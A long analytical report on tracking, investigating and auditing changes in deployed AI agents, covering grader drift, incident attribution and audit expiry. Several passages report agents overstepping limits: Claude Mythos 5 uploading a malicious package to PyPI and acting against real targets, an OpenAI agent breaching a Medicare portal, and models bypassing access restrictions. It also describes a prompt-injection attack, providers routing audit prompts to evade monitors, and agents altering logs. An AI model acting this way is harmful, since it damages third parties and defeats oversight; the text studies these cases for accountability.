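Zhang and Esposito did not calculate the best interval for Zara because they did not know c or κ. But the company paid its raters about $7,800 a month, or roughly $3,600 a fortnight. By the formula, the best interval would be two weeks if an error of 0.20 in the index cost the company just under $10,000 a week. With the same costs, the best interval ranges from one to four weeks across the 95% interval for the drift rate. This range is much narrower than 1 to 21 weeks because the formula depends on the square root of q.

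The rule also assumes that the company can act on what it learns. An evaluation is worth nothing if the company would make the same repairs whatever it found. Zara's reviewers produced findings every fortnight, but the company deployed changes to the live agent only three times in five months, and no entry in the change log cites a finding. Repairing the agent faster might have helped more than evaluating it more often.

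### The reviewer who hid an improvement

Reviewer A graded part of every batch. Reviewer B joined on 21 May and graded roughly half of each batch from then on. On the same batches, B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's, so B's arrival pulled down the average even though the agent was improving. Between 9 May and 10 August, the raw average rose by only 0.13, but Zhang and Esposito found a rise of 0.48 after correcting for the reviewers. Over the whole study, the corrected index rose by 0.53, while the raw trend was nearly flat.

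This correction is possible because reviewers who shared a batch graded the same version of the agent, so the difference between their averages estimates the difference in their severity. The estimate assumes that neither reviewer systematically received harder interviews. Because A graded every batch, her scores alone can also be used to compare March with August. They show a slightly steeper improvement than the corrected figures, so the finding that the agent improved doesn't depend on the correction.

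A single correction for each reviewer would not work for every part of the checklist. Reviewer B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than Reviewer A on latency, which requires judging how long a pause is too long, but the two agreed on whether the video froze. B also flagged fewer critical failures than A.

The index rose by 0.20 around the April deployment, even though the critical-failure rate also rose by 4.7 percentage points. The smoothed critical-failure rate peaked at 6.3% in May before falling. Some of those failures may have been recording faults, because a bug could overwrite part of an interview when a candidate reconnected.

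### One unexplained step

To find out how much of the movement came from deployments, Zhang and Esposito re-estimated the drift rate while letting the index jump freely at certain points, so that movement at those points no longer counted as drift.

| Where the index could jump freely | Weekly standard deviation of remaining movement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.075 | 0.041 to 0.142 |
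| At the three deployments | 0.086 | 0.041 to 0.180 |
| At the deployments and in late May | 0.000 | 0 to 0.151 |

Excluding the deployments barely changed the estimated drift rate, so most of the measured movement happened between them. But excluding late May as well reduced the estimate to zero. The largest shift in the index, 0.34, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the last deployment. One shift of that size in the study's 19 weeks contributes 0.34²/19, or about 0.006 a week, which is close to the entire drift rate.

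The five-week figure is therefore closer to a summary of one event than a measured rate of decay. If changes come in steps, an old evaluation stays accurate until a step makes it wrong. At an average of one step every 19 weeks, the chance of a step within five weeks is 1 − e^(−5/19), or 23%. That estimate is very rough, because a single event is compatible with rates from one step every three or four weeks to one every 14 years.

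The step also coincided with B's arrival. The correction assumes that B was 0.79 stricter in every batch, but the gap on 1 June was only 0.53. B graded about half of that batch, so the correction may have inflated the batch's score by around 0.13. A could also have changed her standards once she had a colleague. Zhang and Esposito acknowledge that if both reviewers' standards drifted together, the result would look exactly like a change in the agent.

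If the agent's performance really did change, there are several possible causes. The April deployment may have taken weeks to have its full effect, or someone may have changed a setting outside the code repository. The vendor could also have updated the underlying model without renaming it, since the fixed name did not guarantee a fixed snapshot. This is plausible because *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports behavioural drift under an unchanged model identifier, with no notice from the provider. The mix of people being interviewed also changed. Software roles grew from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May, and from June more candidates arrived through search and advertising instead of referrals.

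The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the graded recordings don't identify the job or the candidate and the log doesn't cover every setting. A complete version record would have shown any change missing from the log, and an endpoint monitor might have caught a vendor update. The company could also have run the same simulated interviews every fortnight, so that a change in the candidates could not have caused a jump in those scores.

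Support tickets offer some outside evidence of improvement. From May to September, interview-related tickets fell by about 10% a month relative to technical-issue tickets, and by about 7% a month relative to the estimated number of interviews. But tickets per interview rose in June and July before falling. The tickets therefore support the general direction of the index but not a sudden improvement in late May.

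### When the grader is a language model

Many companies use a language model to grade their agents. Like the agent, the grader can change without notice, so companies should treat each version as a different grader.

Different versions of a model can judge the same work very differently. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had successive models review the same submissions to a machine-learning conference. On the main sample of 24 papers, Claude Opus 4.6 favoured accepting 82%, while Opus 5.5, released seven months later, favoured accepting 12%. Human reviewers favoured acceptance in 31% of their reviews. Rerunning either version changed only one verdict. When Guo told both versions to accept roughly the top 30% of papers, they still differed by 79 percentage points. If a company switched graders like this halfway through a year, an agent that hadn't changed would appear to get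 much worse.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models as graders of 977 Portuguese essays. The average score shifted in every pair, by 19 to 133 points out of 1,000. Three of the newer models were stricter than their older counterparts, and two were more lenient.

The grader's behaviour can also change when its model name stays the same. In *QuantiBias* (2026), a Gemini grader no longer gave 24 of 75 answers their original label when it graded them again. The researchers had changed nothing. The likely cause was that the command-line program they used to reach Gemini had updated itself and begun adding about 520 tokens before their prompt.

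Correcting the average is not always enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared older and newer versions of three open models on a fixed set of research proposals. It found three kinds of change, each calling for a different response.

| Change in the grader | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The whole scale shifts | Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations | Recalibrate the scores |
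| Items change order | Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals but more lenient on strong ones | Regrade the old items or keep the old grader |
| Scores stop telling items apart | Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score | Do not use the new grader |

Subtracting a constant from Gemma 4's scores would make them worse for either the weak proposals or the strong ones. Mistral-Small 3.2 still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, so someone who read a few of its reviews could easily have missed the problem.

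### Fixed reference cases and overlapping graders

The best protection is a fixed set of old cases that people have already graded. The deployer has the current grader rescore them at regular intervals. Because the cases are fixed, a change in the agent cannot affect these scores, so if the scores change, the grader has changed.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested this idea on recorded AI responses with human ratings. Li simulated a silent update by replacing the grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The monitor detected the change in all 60 runs when there were 200 reference cases and one was regraded after every fifth new item. With 50 cases and one regraded after every twentieth item, it detected the change in only 4.

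Too few reference checks can also lead the deployer to blame the wrong system. In another test, the grader suddenly became much harsher. With the smaller set-up, the monitor wrongly flagged the agent in 48 of 60 runs because falling scores on new items triggered an alarm before the reference cases did. After such an alarm, Li's rule waits for a set number of items to see whether the reference cases trigger one too. A longer wait reduces these mistakes but delays the response to a real problem. If the agent and the grader change at about the same time, the rule flags the grader, so the deployer should regrade recent work before concluding that the agent is fine.

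The update to Gemini 3.5 Flash took about 500 items to detect, or two and a half weeks for an agent that handles 200 tasks a week. To avoid that delay, a deployer could regrade all 200 reference cases before each evaluation instead of spreading them over incoming work. Smaller sets are enough to detect large shifts. In Sunkavalli's study, regrading 20 essays had at least an 86% chance of detecting four of the five version changes, but detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays.

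The reference cases should resemble the agent's current work and include its important failures. They should also stay private, since public cases may be in a newer grader's training data. Guo found that Claude Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 already-decided papers that it marked as recognised, when 5 acceptances were expected.

Overlap works for model graders much as it did for Zara's reviewers. Before a provider retires the old grader, the deployer can have both versions grade the same batch and estimate the difference in severity. If the old grader is no longer available, the new one can regrade stored transcripts from earlier batches. Comparing named versions does not reveal a silent change to a grader, but a second grader from another provider can help, because the gap between their scores will shift if only one of them changes.

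### Measurements that keep looking normal

Sometimes an agent gets worse but its evaluation score barely changes. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) distinguishes failures that an available but unused measurement would catch from failures that no available signal can reveal. A deployer can detect the first kind by adding a check but needs a new source of evidence to detect the second.

Bajaj has much weaker evidence of how common these failures are. The abstract describes 50 "real-world production incidents", but 14 are synthetic. Of the other 36, Bajaj classifies 19, or 53%, as silent, meaning that people found them through an audit, a manual review or a complaint rather than an alert. The incidents come largely from court documents, regulators, the press and company reports, so 53% is not an estimate of how often deployed agents fail silently.

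Some of the examples do not fit either. Bajaj presents the British Post Office's Horizon system as an AI failure, but Horizon is accounting software. *Mata v. Avianca*, the court case about legal citations invented by ChatGPT, is a leading example of a failure without an alert, yet the incident table labels its detection "delayed", not "silent". Bajaj also describes a training bug that replaced separate values for each token with an average over the whole sequence, but the title of the cited software fix describes this replacement as the repair.

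Zara's case is better documented. In May and June 2026, an unreleased version of the agent got much worse in testing. The reviewers' overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, but the checklist index barely moved, from 0.02 to −0.11. Whatever bothered the reviewers was not on the checklist, so if the form had contained only the checklist, the reviews would have given the company almost no warning. The regression never reached the live agent, though Zhang and Esposito could not tell whether the reviews or the engineers' own tests stopped it.

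## When an agent causes harm, can the incident be traced to a change?

When an agent causes real damage, its latest update is an obvious place to look for the cause. Suppose a support agent pays a $5,000 refund to the wrong customer two days after the deployer edited its prompt. A good version record will show whether the edited prompt was running when the agent paid the refund. Finding out whether the edit made the agent fail more often takes failure counts or an experiment. It is much harder to determine whether the edit caused this particular refund, because the agent had occasionally paid the wrong customer before the edit and might have done so this time without it.

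### The excess fraction

Suppose the edit raised the failure rate from 1% to 1.5%. Over 10,000 tasks, the old configuration would have failed about 100 times, and the new one fails about 150 times. The extra 50 failures are due to the edit, which is one in three of the 150. In general, if a change raises the failure rate from p₀ to p₁, the share of failures due to the change is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

An investigator who knows only that the agent failed after the edit can put the chance that the edit was responsible at about one in three, which is the excess fraction. The edit becomes the more likely explanation only if it more than doubled the failure rate.

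The formula assumes that nothing else changed at the same time, including the mix of tasks and the share of failures that people notice. It also assumes that the edit prevented no failures. Suppose the edit fixed 40 of the 100 old failures and introduced 90 new ones. The total is still 150, but 90 of them, or 60%, are due to the edit. If it fixed all 100 and introduced 150, the edit caused all of the current failures. So one in three is a minimum, and the true share can't be calculated from failure counts alone.

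The rates are also only estimates. If the agent failed 20 times in 2,000 tasks before the edit and 30 times in 2,000 tasks after it, the 95% interval for the excess fraction runs from below zero to about 62%. Reliably distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 1.5% rate takes about 7,700 tasks per version, which means running each version for about nine months at 200 tasks a week.

Details of the incident can change the estimate greatly. Suppose refunds make up a tenth of the agent's tasks, and their failure rate rose from 1% to 6% while the rate for everything else stayed at 1%. The overall rate still goes from 1% to 1.5%, but the edit now accounts for five out of six failed refunds and none of the other failures. However, each task type has fewer failures to count, and an investigator who tries enough groupings will find one in which the rate rose by chance.

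### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained in spring 2026 that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three separate changes. The table shows what a Claude Opus 4.6 user with the default settings would have received.

| Dates | Default reasoning effort | Session memory bug | Length limit in the system prompt |
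|---|---|---|---|
| Before 4 March | High | No | No |
| 4 to 25 March | Medium | No | No |
| 26 March to 6 April | Medium | Yes | No |
| 7 to 9 April | High | Yes | No |
| 10 to 15 April | High | No | No |
| 16 to 19 April | High | No | Yes |
| From 20 April | High | No | No |

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort on 4 March because long reasoning sometimes made the program look frozen. In the company's own tests, the model was slightly less capable but much faster at medium effort. A message in the program explained the change, so users who read it knew about the new default. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. After more complaints, the company reversed the change on 7 April.

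On 26 March, Anthropic released the second change, which was meant to make it cheaper to resume a session idle for more than an hour by deleting the model's old reasoning once. A bug made the software delete it again on every later turn. Claude kept working but lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and picked odd tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

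On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy, and added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Together with other prompt edits, it made Claude Code worse at coding, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, but at first it could not distinguish them from the usual variation in user feedback, and its evaluations did not reproduce the problems. The memory bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and code reviews, automated tests and the staff's own use of the product did not catch it. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and accidentally suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than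 a week to find the cause.

The length limit had passed several weeks of internal testing. Staff found the damage when they removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If an instruction lowers an agent's pass rate from 70% to 67%, an evaluation needs about 3,800 runs with the instruction and 3,800 without it to detect the drop reliably. By the excess-fraction formula, only about one in eleven of the failures with the instruction would be due to it.

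People outside the company had much less information, and in that position it is easy to blame a known change for problems caused by an undisclosed one. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) linked the complaints to the lower effort setting on 14 April, nine days before Anthropic explained what had happened. The article does not mention the memory bug, which Anthropic had fixed on 10 April. But it quotes a research manager at Microsoft who found Claude Code sloppy even with effort set to the maximum, which a lower default cannot explain.

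Nolan also describes a widely shared log analysis, apparently by an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, which found that Claude had started to read fewer files before editing code. The head of Claude Code replied that the analysis had probably misread part of the data, because Anthropic had hidden the model's reasoning from users without reducing it. The shift in the logs also seems to have begun in late February, before any of the three changes. The logs could be good evidence that Claude Code behaved differently, but not of the cause.

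None of the changes affected the model endpoint that Anthropic's customers call from their own software, so an endpoint monitor would have correctly reported no change. A problem that appears in Claude Code but not at the endpoint probably comes from the prompt, the settings or the surrounding software. But the changes did reach the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit that other companies use to build agents. A deployer could therefore have inherited the memory bug while its record showed the same model name and the same prompt.

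### Undoing a change

Rollback means restoring the old version to see whether the failures stop. It is usually the right first response to an agent that is still causing harm, because it can help before anyone understands the cause. It is less reliable as evidence of what the cause was. When Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April, people with idle sessions still had the memory bug for three more days, and they could have concluded that effort was never the problem. Companies also tend to roll back after an unusually bad week, so an ordinary week will then look like a recovery. Switching between the two versions several times on a random schedule deals with both problems, if the failures are harmless enough.

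A rollback may also be incomplete. Notes the agent wrote to its memory under the new version will still influence the old one unless the deployer restores the memory too. If the provider has retired the old model, the deployer can't restore the old configuration.

Ablation means removing one part of a configuration at a time, as Anthropic did with the lines of its prompt. It can show which part of a large update caused the harm, but it can miss parts that work together. If two lines each cause the same problem, removing either one alone changes nothing. Testing every combination of ten lines would take 1,024 versions of the prompt. Testing many lines also raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 harmless lines and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, there is a 64% chance that at least one appears harmful, so an investigator should use new tasks to retest any line that does. Ablation also works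 only on parts that the investigator controls, so a deployer can delete a line of its own prompt but not the provider's safety filter.

If a change reaches some users before others, those still waiting for it can serve as a comparison group. Suppose the failure rate rises from 1% to 1.8% among users who have the update and from 1% to 1.3% among those who don't. If both groups' rates would have risen by the same 0.3 percentage points without the update, the best estimate of its effect is the remaining 0.5 points.

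The memory bug in Claude Code would have suited this method, because it could affect only sessions resumed after an hour. An analyst could compare the rise in failures after 26 March in resumed sessions with the rise in uninterrupted ones. Resumed sessions may well involve harder work, but that would have been true before 26 March too, so comparing the rises removes that difference.

The comparison fails if everyone gets the update at once or if nobody logged who had it. It can also mislead if users choose when to update, since people who update early may give the agent different work. It is little help with a single rare accident, which won't happen often enough in any group of users to compare rates.

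### Replaying the incident

An investigator can study an incident by loading the transcript up to a chosen moment and letting the agent continue from there. A single replay proves very little. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that, in a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. If every run carried the same risk, there would be a 31% chance of seeing no such actions in five more. Reproducing a failure with a 1.5% chance of recurring in each replay could take about 200 replays, by the rule of three.

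This randomness also complicates the claim that a change "caused" a failure. Suppose that, on the exact task that went wrong, the old version fails in 10% of replays and the new version fails in 15%. The old version would probably have got the task right, but so would the new version on another try. Replay gives a failure rate for each version on that task. The excess fraction is again one in three, and more replays would make that figure more precise but wouldn't show whether the change caused this particular failure.

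Anthropic used repeated replay to investigate another incident with Mythos 5. The model's task was to break into a fictional company's computers. According to the prompt, it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

Staff edited the transcript at several points and replayed it. At one point, stronger evidence that the systems were real led the model to write that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the test environment in roughly 45% of replays. When a line stated that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. This is fairly strong evidence that an explicit statement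 would have changed what happened and that subtler clues would not.

The result depends on where the edit goes, though. A reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing in the transcript, but in only 40% when three more turns followed it. Anthropic also warns that a replay from the middle of a transcript inherits all the earlier bad behaviour. If a new prompt caused the agent to misbehave in its first few steps, restoring the old prompt at step 60 may make no difference, and the investigator could wrongly conclude that the new prompt wasn't the cause.

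Reproducing the outside world is also difficult. Once the agent departs from the log, the tools' replies have to be simulated, as in shadow mode. In many of Anthropic's replays, another Claude model simulated them. Calling the real tools doesn't help if they have changed since the incident, for example because a website has fixed the flaw that the agent exploited.

Replay can also show that the recorded outcome was unusual. In a related incident, an internal research model identified its target as a real system and stopped the attack. In most replays, it continued. A report based only on the transcript would have made the model look safer than it was.

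To compare versions, Anthropic rebuilt the scenario as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. With the newer models as the baseline, the excess fraction is five in eight. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their rates against real targets could be quite different. Anthropic also searched its training data for what had made Mythos 5 so ready to dismiss the evidence, but found no definitive root cause. It could therefore link the behaviour to a version but not to a particular change in training, even though it had trained the model itself.

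### What investigators need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers the most complete framework for such investigations. It borrows from aviation and other safety-critical fields, where investigators look for a chain of causes, and sorts the possible causes of an agent incident into three groups.

| Group | What it covers | Possible cause of the $5,000 refund |
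|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt, surrounding software | The new prompt dropped a rule about checking account numbers |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | The customer database returned an old record |
| Cognitive errors | Mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | The agent overlooked a warning in the database's reply |

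One incident can have causes in all three groups. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe visible errors, which the other two kinds of factor cause. The term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

Many incidents are also not caused by a recent change. In 2025, researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues attribute this to an attacker's message, software that failed to filter it, and a model that followed its instructions. An agent with the same weakness could run unchanged for a year before someone sent it such an email. An investigator who looked only for the latest update would find nothing, or would blame an update that didn't cause the harm.

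Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to identify the configuration, much as a version record does, so that investigators can test explanations like these. Developers and deployers would keep more sensitive material to share with investigators on request: full inputs and outputs for every component, the model's reasoning, the state of each tool before and after use, and a change log for every model version. In serious cases, investigators might also get access to the original model in its original software environment. They could then replay the incident even after the provider had withdrawn the model from sale, if it kept a copy.

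The model's reasoning is useful evidence of why it acted, but not proof. In July 2026, Anthropic described its test incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In September, after the replay experiments, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a longer list for attacks on agents. Two editors drew it up with input from their 23 co-authors, who are experts from universities and industry. The list adds every read from and write to the agent's memory, because an attacker may have planted something there weeks earlier. It also adds who delegated the task to whom, with whose permissions, and all messages between agents. Reports would distinguish what the agent was allowed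 to do from what it did. For example, a deployer may have required human approval for large refunds, but staff clicked "approve" without reading.

Their list has no separate entry for the model version or for recent changes, so it would have to be used alongside a scheme that records them. It also rests on expert judgement. Neither team has tested whether investigators with all this information reach the right answer more often. Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which items should be mandatory, and whether the main purpose is to reproduce an incident or to provide evidence for a court. Reproducing an incident takes the full context and a working copy of the system, while a court needs to know that nobody has altered the log. A compromised agent might alter its own log, so Pustozerova and colleagues want the deployer to store it where tampering would show.

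### When nobody notices for months

All of these methods get weaker with time. One example is an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government website, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent, researching medical spending, breaks into a Medicare statistics portal | 0 |
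| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after reviewing billions of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |

Confirming the vulnerability in September showed that someone could have broken in, but not what the agent had done in June. To learn that, the agency needed its own server logs from June or an account from OpenAI. OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of program files and created a small test file, and that there was no evidence it had seen patients' records. The agency was already strengthening the portal's security while it investigated, which was sensible, but such repairs can overwrite traces unless someone copies the server first.

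The published record also isn't enough to determine whether any change to the agent contributed to the breach. The agent lacked the safeguards that OpenAI's public models usually have, and their absence is an obvious possible cause. To test this, OpenAI would have to rerun the task with and without the safeguards, against a copy of the portal as it was in June.

After scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July. In August, staff found transcripts that the scan had missed, and these revealed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, which it could do only because it had kept them, and found nothing else as serious. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, and that a slow attack may take longer than that to come to light. Anthropic's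 fourth incident took more than six months to find. Ordinary customer data can be kept for a much shorter time. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and kept nothing under its agreements with some business customers.

Sometimes the victim has no useful evidence even on the first day. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that exploited software flaws, worked around access restrictions and submitted forms on real websites. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a form to tell a police department that it might have information about a homicide, and left the name and contact fields blank, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The police could not tell from the form that a language model had filled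 it in, let alone which version, and only Anthropic's logs could link the form to the model.

Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact, and that it notified every agency involved. It withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but outsiders can't check the company's assessment without that information.

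### Missing records and responsibility

Anthropic controls Claude Code's model, system prompt and surrounding software. It could rule out the endpoint immediately, but still took until 20 April to resolve problems that users began reporting in early March. Most agents combine the work of several companies, each of which can see only its own part.

The incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests show how responsibility can be unclear even when only two parties are involved. An outside partner built the test environments. A misunderstanding between that partner and Anthropic left them connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened in an isolated environment, but it also says that Claude should behave properly when other safeguards fail. These views are compatible.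 If the harm required both an open connection and reckless behavior by the model, removing either would have prevented it, so the excess fraction is 100% for each. Excess fractions can therefore add up to more than 100%, so a court or an insurer can't use them to divide the costs.

When records are missing, investigators may not even be able to list the possible causes. Suppose the $5,000 refund went wrong because a payment company had changed how its tool reads customer numbers. The payment company publishes no release history, the model provider doesn't disclose how it routed requests that day, and the deployer logged its prompt edit but not the tool's replies. The prompt edit is the only change on record, so the deployer will probably get the blame, and it might have looked better if it had logged nothing. A deployer can protect itself by saving every tool reply, which would show the payment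 tool returning the wrong customer. It can also contractually require the provider and the toolmaker to keep change logs and hand them over after an incident.

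## What can an audit certify about an agent that changes afterwards?

An audit tests one configuration of an agent over a few days or weeks, but customers, insurers and regulators rely on the result for months. The agent's model, prompt or tools may change during that time, so an auditor has to consider possible changes as well as the configuration tested.

If changes arrive at random at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance that none has arrived t years after an audit is e^(−λt). Chauvin and colleagues detected an average of 0.8 changes a year on each endpoint at the provider Chutes and 2.2 at Fireworks. The table applies the formula to these two rates and to an agent whose deployer changes something every three weeks on average.

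| Changes per year | Chance of no change after 1 month | After 3 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 94% | 82% | 45% |
| 2.2 | 83% | 58% | 11% |
| 17.3 | 24% | 1% | Almost zero |

The first two rows may be too favourable, since the researchers' strict threshold missed small changes and they monitored only endpoints. But many changes are harmless, though nobody has measured what share of them matter for safety. If only one in ten does, an endpoint that changes at the Fireworks rate has an 80% chance of going a year without a change that matters.

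Suppose an auditor reports that a particular configuration of an agent completed 3,000 billing tasks in the first week of March without a severe failure. That report will remain true even if the agent changes, but a report that the agent "is safe" could be wrong the next day. To say anything about the agent that customers use in June, the auditor needs a reason to think that the March result still applies. The table compares five ways to provide that reason.

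| Remedy | What it establishes | Main cost | How a provider could comply without being safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The agent passed recently | Repeated audits | Hold back a risky update until the day after the audit |
| New test after each change | The changes that someone reported have passed | Testing, and slower updates | Split a large change into small ones that need no test |
| Continuous monitoring | The endpoint's behaviour has not visibly shifted | Little for an endpoint, much more for whole tasks | Recognise the monitor's requests and treat them differently |
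| Change plan approved in advance | Changes stay within agreed limits | Expert work before launch | Write a plan that covers almost anything |
| Proof of identity | A particular model produced the answer | Special hardware or slow calculations | Keep serving the same unsafe model |

### Expiry dates and new tests

The right expiry date depends on how often the agent changes and how much doubt its users can accept. If they want at least a 90% chance that the endpoint is still the one the auditor tested, the result should expire after

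t = −ln(0.9)/λ,

which is 48 days at 0.8 changes a year and 17 days at 2.2. An audit of 3,000 tasks costs $3,750 to run at the earlier price of $1.25 a task. Renewing it that often would cost about $28,000 a year at the lower rate and $78,000 at the higher one, before paying anyone to judge the transcripts. A single expiry date for all agents would therefore be too long for some and needlessly expensive for others. The five-week estimate for the interview agent Zara falls within this range, but it was very uncertain.

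A certificate with an expiry date stays valid until that date, even if the agent changes the day after the audit. A provider that knows the audit schedule can also keep the agent stable for the test and release riskier updates afterwards. Auditors could prevent this by holding renewal audits on random dates.

Pan and colleagues recommend a new test after each change, which deals with the cause more directly. They want deployers to write a "reliability case", an argument that sets out the operating conditions, the measurements, the tests and the changes that require a new test.

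Deployers then need to decide which changes are large enough to count. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has looked at two approaches to this question for general-purpose models. One compares the abilities of the old and new models, or their answers to individual questions. The other uses indirect measures of how the developer altered the model.

Any threshold for retesting gives a company an incentive to split up its changes. Suppose a three-percentage-point drop in the pass rate triggers a new test, and a company makes ten updates that each lower the pass rate by one point. No single update triggers a test, but the agent ends up ten points worse. The deployer should therefore compare each new version with the one the auditor tested, as well as the previous one.

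Testing only the part that changed can also miss harm that the change causes elsewhere. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes an imaginary hospital with several AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. But this changes the estimates that reach the second system, which may then give worse warnings even though it has not itself been updated.

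### Monitoring after the audit

An endpoint monitor can make an audit last much longer. If it catches 90% of changes, and each alarm leads to a new test, unnoticed changes occur at a tenth of the original rate. The 17-day expiry period becomes about 25 weeks, and the 48-day one becomes 16 months. Monitoring an endpoint that returns log probabilities costs well under a dollar a year, which makes it by far the best value of the five remedies. But the 90% is an assumption, and the longer periods apply only to the endpoint.

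Someone also has to keep the monitor running. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, a project that tested five language models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. An auditor who relies on an outside monitor should check that somebody has agreed to pay for it until the audit expires.

A provider can fairly easily recognise test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues describe how it could compare each incoming prompt with known test questions, word for word or by meaning. If repeated prompts suggest an audit, it can also send more traffic to the genuine model for a while. A provider that keeps its temperature setting secret can blame a poor benchmark score on that setting.

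Chauvin and colleagues think evasion would be risky, because it could create inconsistencies elsewhere and would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. This is persuasive for large companies, but less so for a reseller with little reputation to lose. They also note that their own monitor would miss a provider making answers shorter at busy times without affecting the first token, though they expect such changes to be rare.

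Providers can also weaken monitoring for legitimate reasons. Researchers showed they could reconstruct a model's scores for every possible next token by using a feature that lets customers adjust them. According to Cai and colleagues, several major providers then removed or restricted the feature. This protected their models from copying but left auditors with less information.

### Approving changes in advance

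Before launch, the company writes a change plan that describes its future updates and the tests each must pass. A regulator or auditor approves the plan once, and the company can then make those updates without asking again. This suits software that changes often, because the safety work does not delay every release.

Under a law passed in December 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a predetermined change control plan for a medical device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what risks they carry. Changes within the plan need no new application. If a model provider silently updated a model used in a device, the manufacturer, not the provider, would have to deal with the consequences. Such an update would fit badly into this scheme, because the manufacturer could not test it before patients were exposed to it.

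A bad update can pass every test in a plan. Suppose one update in ten makes the agent seriously worse, and the required test catches 80% of those. Each update then has a 2% chance of being bad and still passing. If the agent has 17 updates a year, the company has a 29% chance of accepting at least one bad update in that year, even if it follows the plan perfectly. A plan should therefore include regular tests of the whole agent and a way to undo updates.

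A company can also defeat the purpose by writing a plan so broad that it covers nearly any change, such as one that says only that the company "may replace the language model with an improved version". CERRE points out that companies have a strategic choice, because a broader initial assessment means fewer new assessments later. Choosing a broader assessment can be reasonable if the company tests the whole range of changes. CERRE is a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. Both companies supported the series that includes its paper, though CERRE says they bear no responsibility for the contents.

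### Proving which model ran

A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a processor, designed so that even the company running the computer cannot secretly read or alter what happens inside. A provider can use one to prove which model it is serving:

1. The provider loads the model and its serving software into the sealed-off area.
2. The chip computes a hash of what it has loaded and signs it with a key built into the hardware.
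3. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the model the auditor tested.

If the hashes match, the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider's word. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, so a company could use this method for a secret model. Cai and colleagues add that the serving software would have to be open source, and that someone would have to publish or verify the correct hashes.

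A test on a small Llama model running on one Nvidia chip measured how much the secure version slows responses. With 64 requests at once, it produced 3% less text per second and took 16% longer to start answering. With a single request, it produced 15% less text per second and took 9% longer to start. A busy provider cares mostly about total output, so a 3% loss seems acceptable. But the test did not cover a large model spread across many chips, and the method works only if providers choose to offer it.

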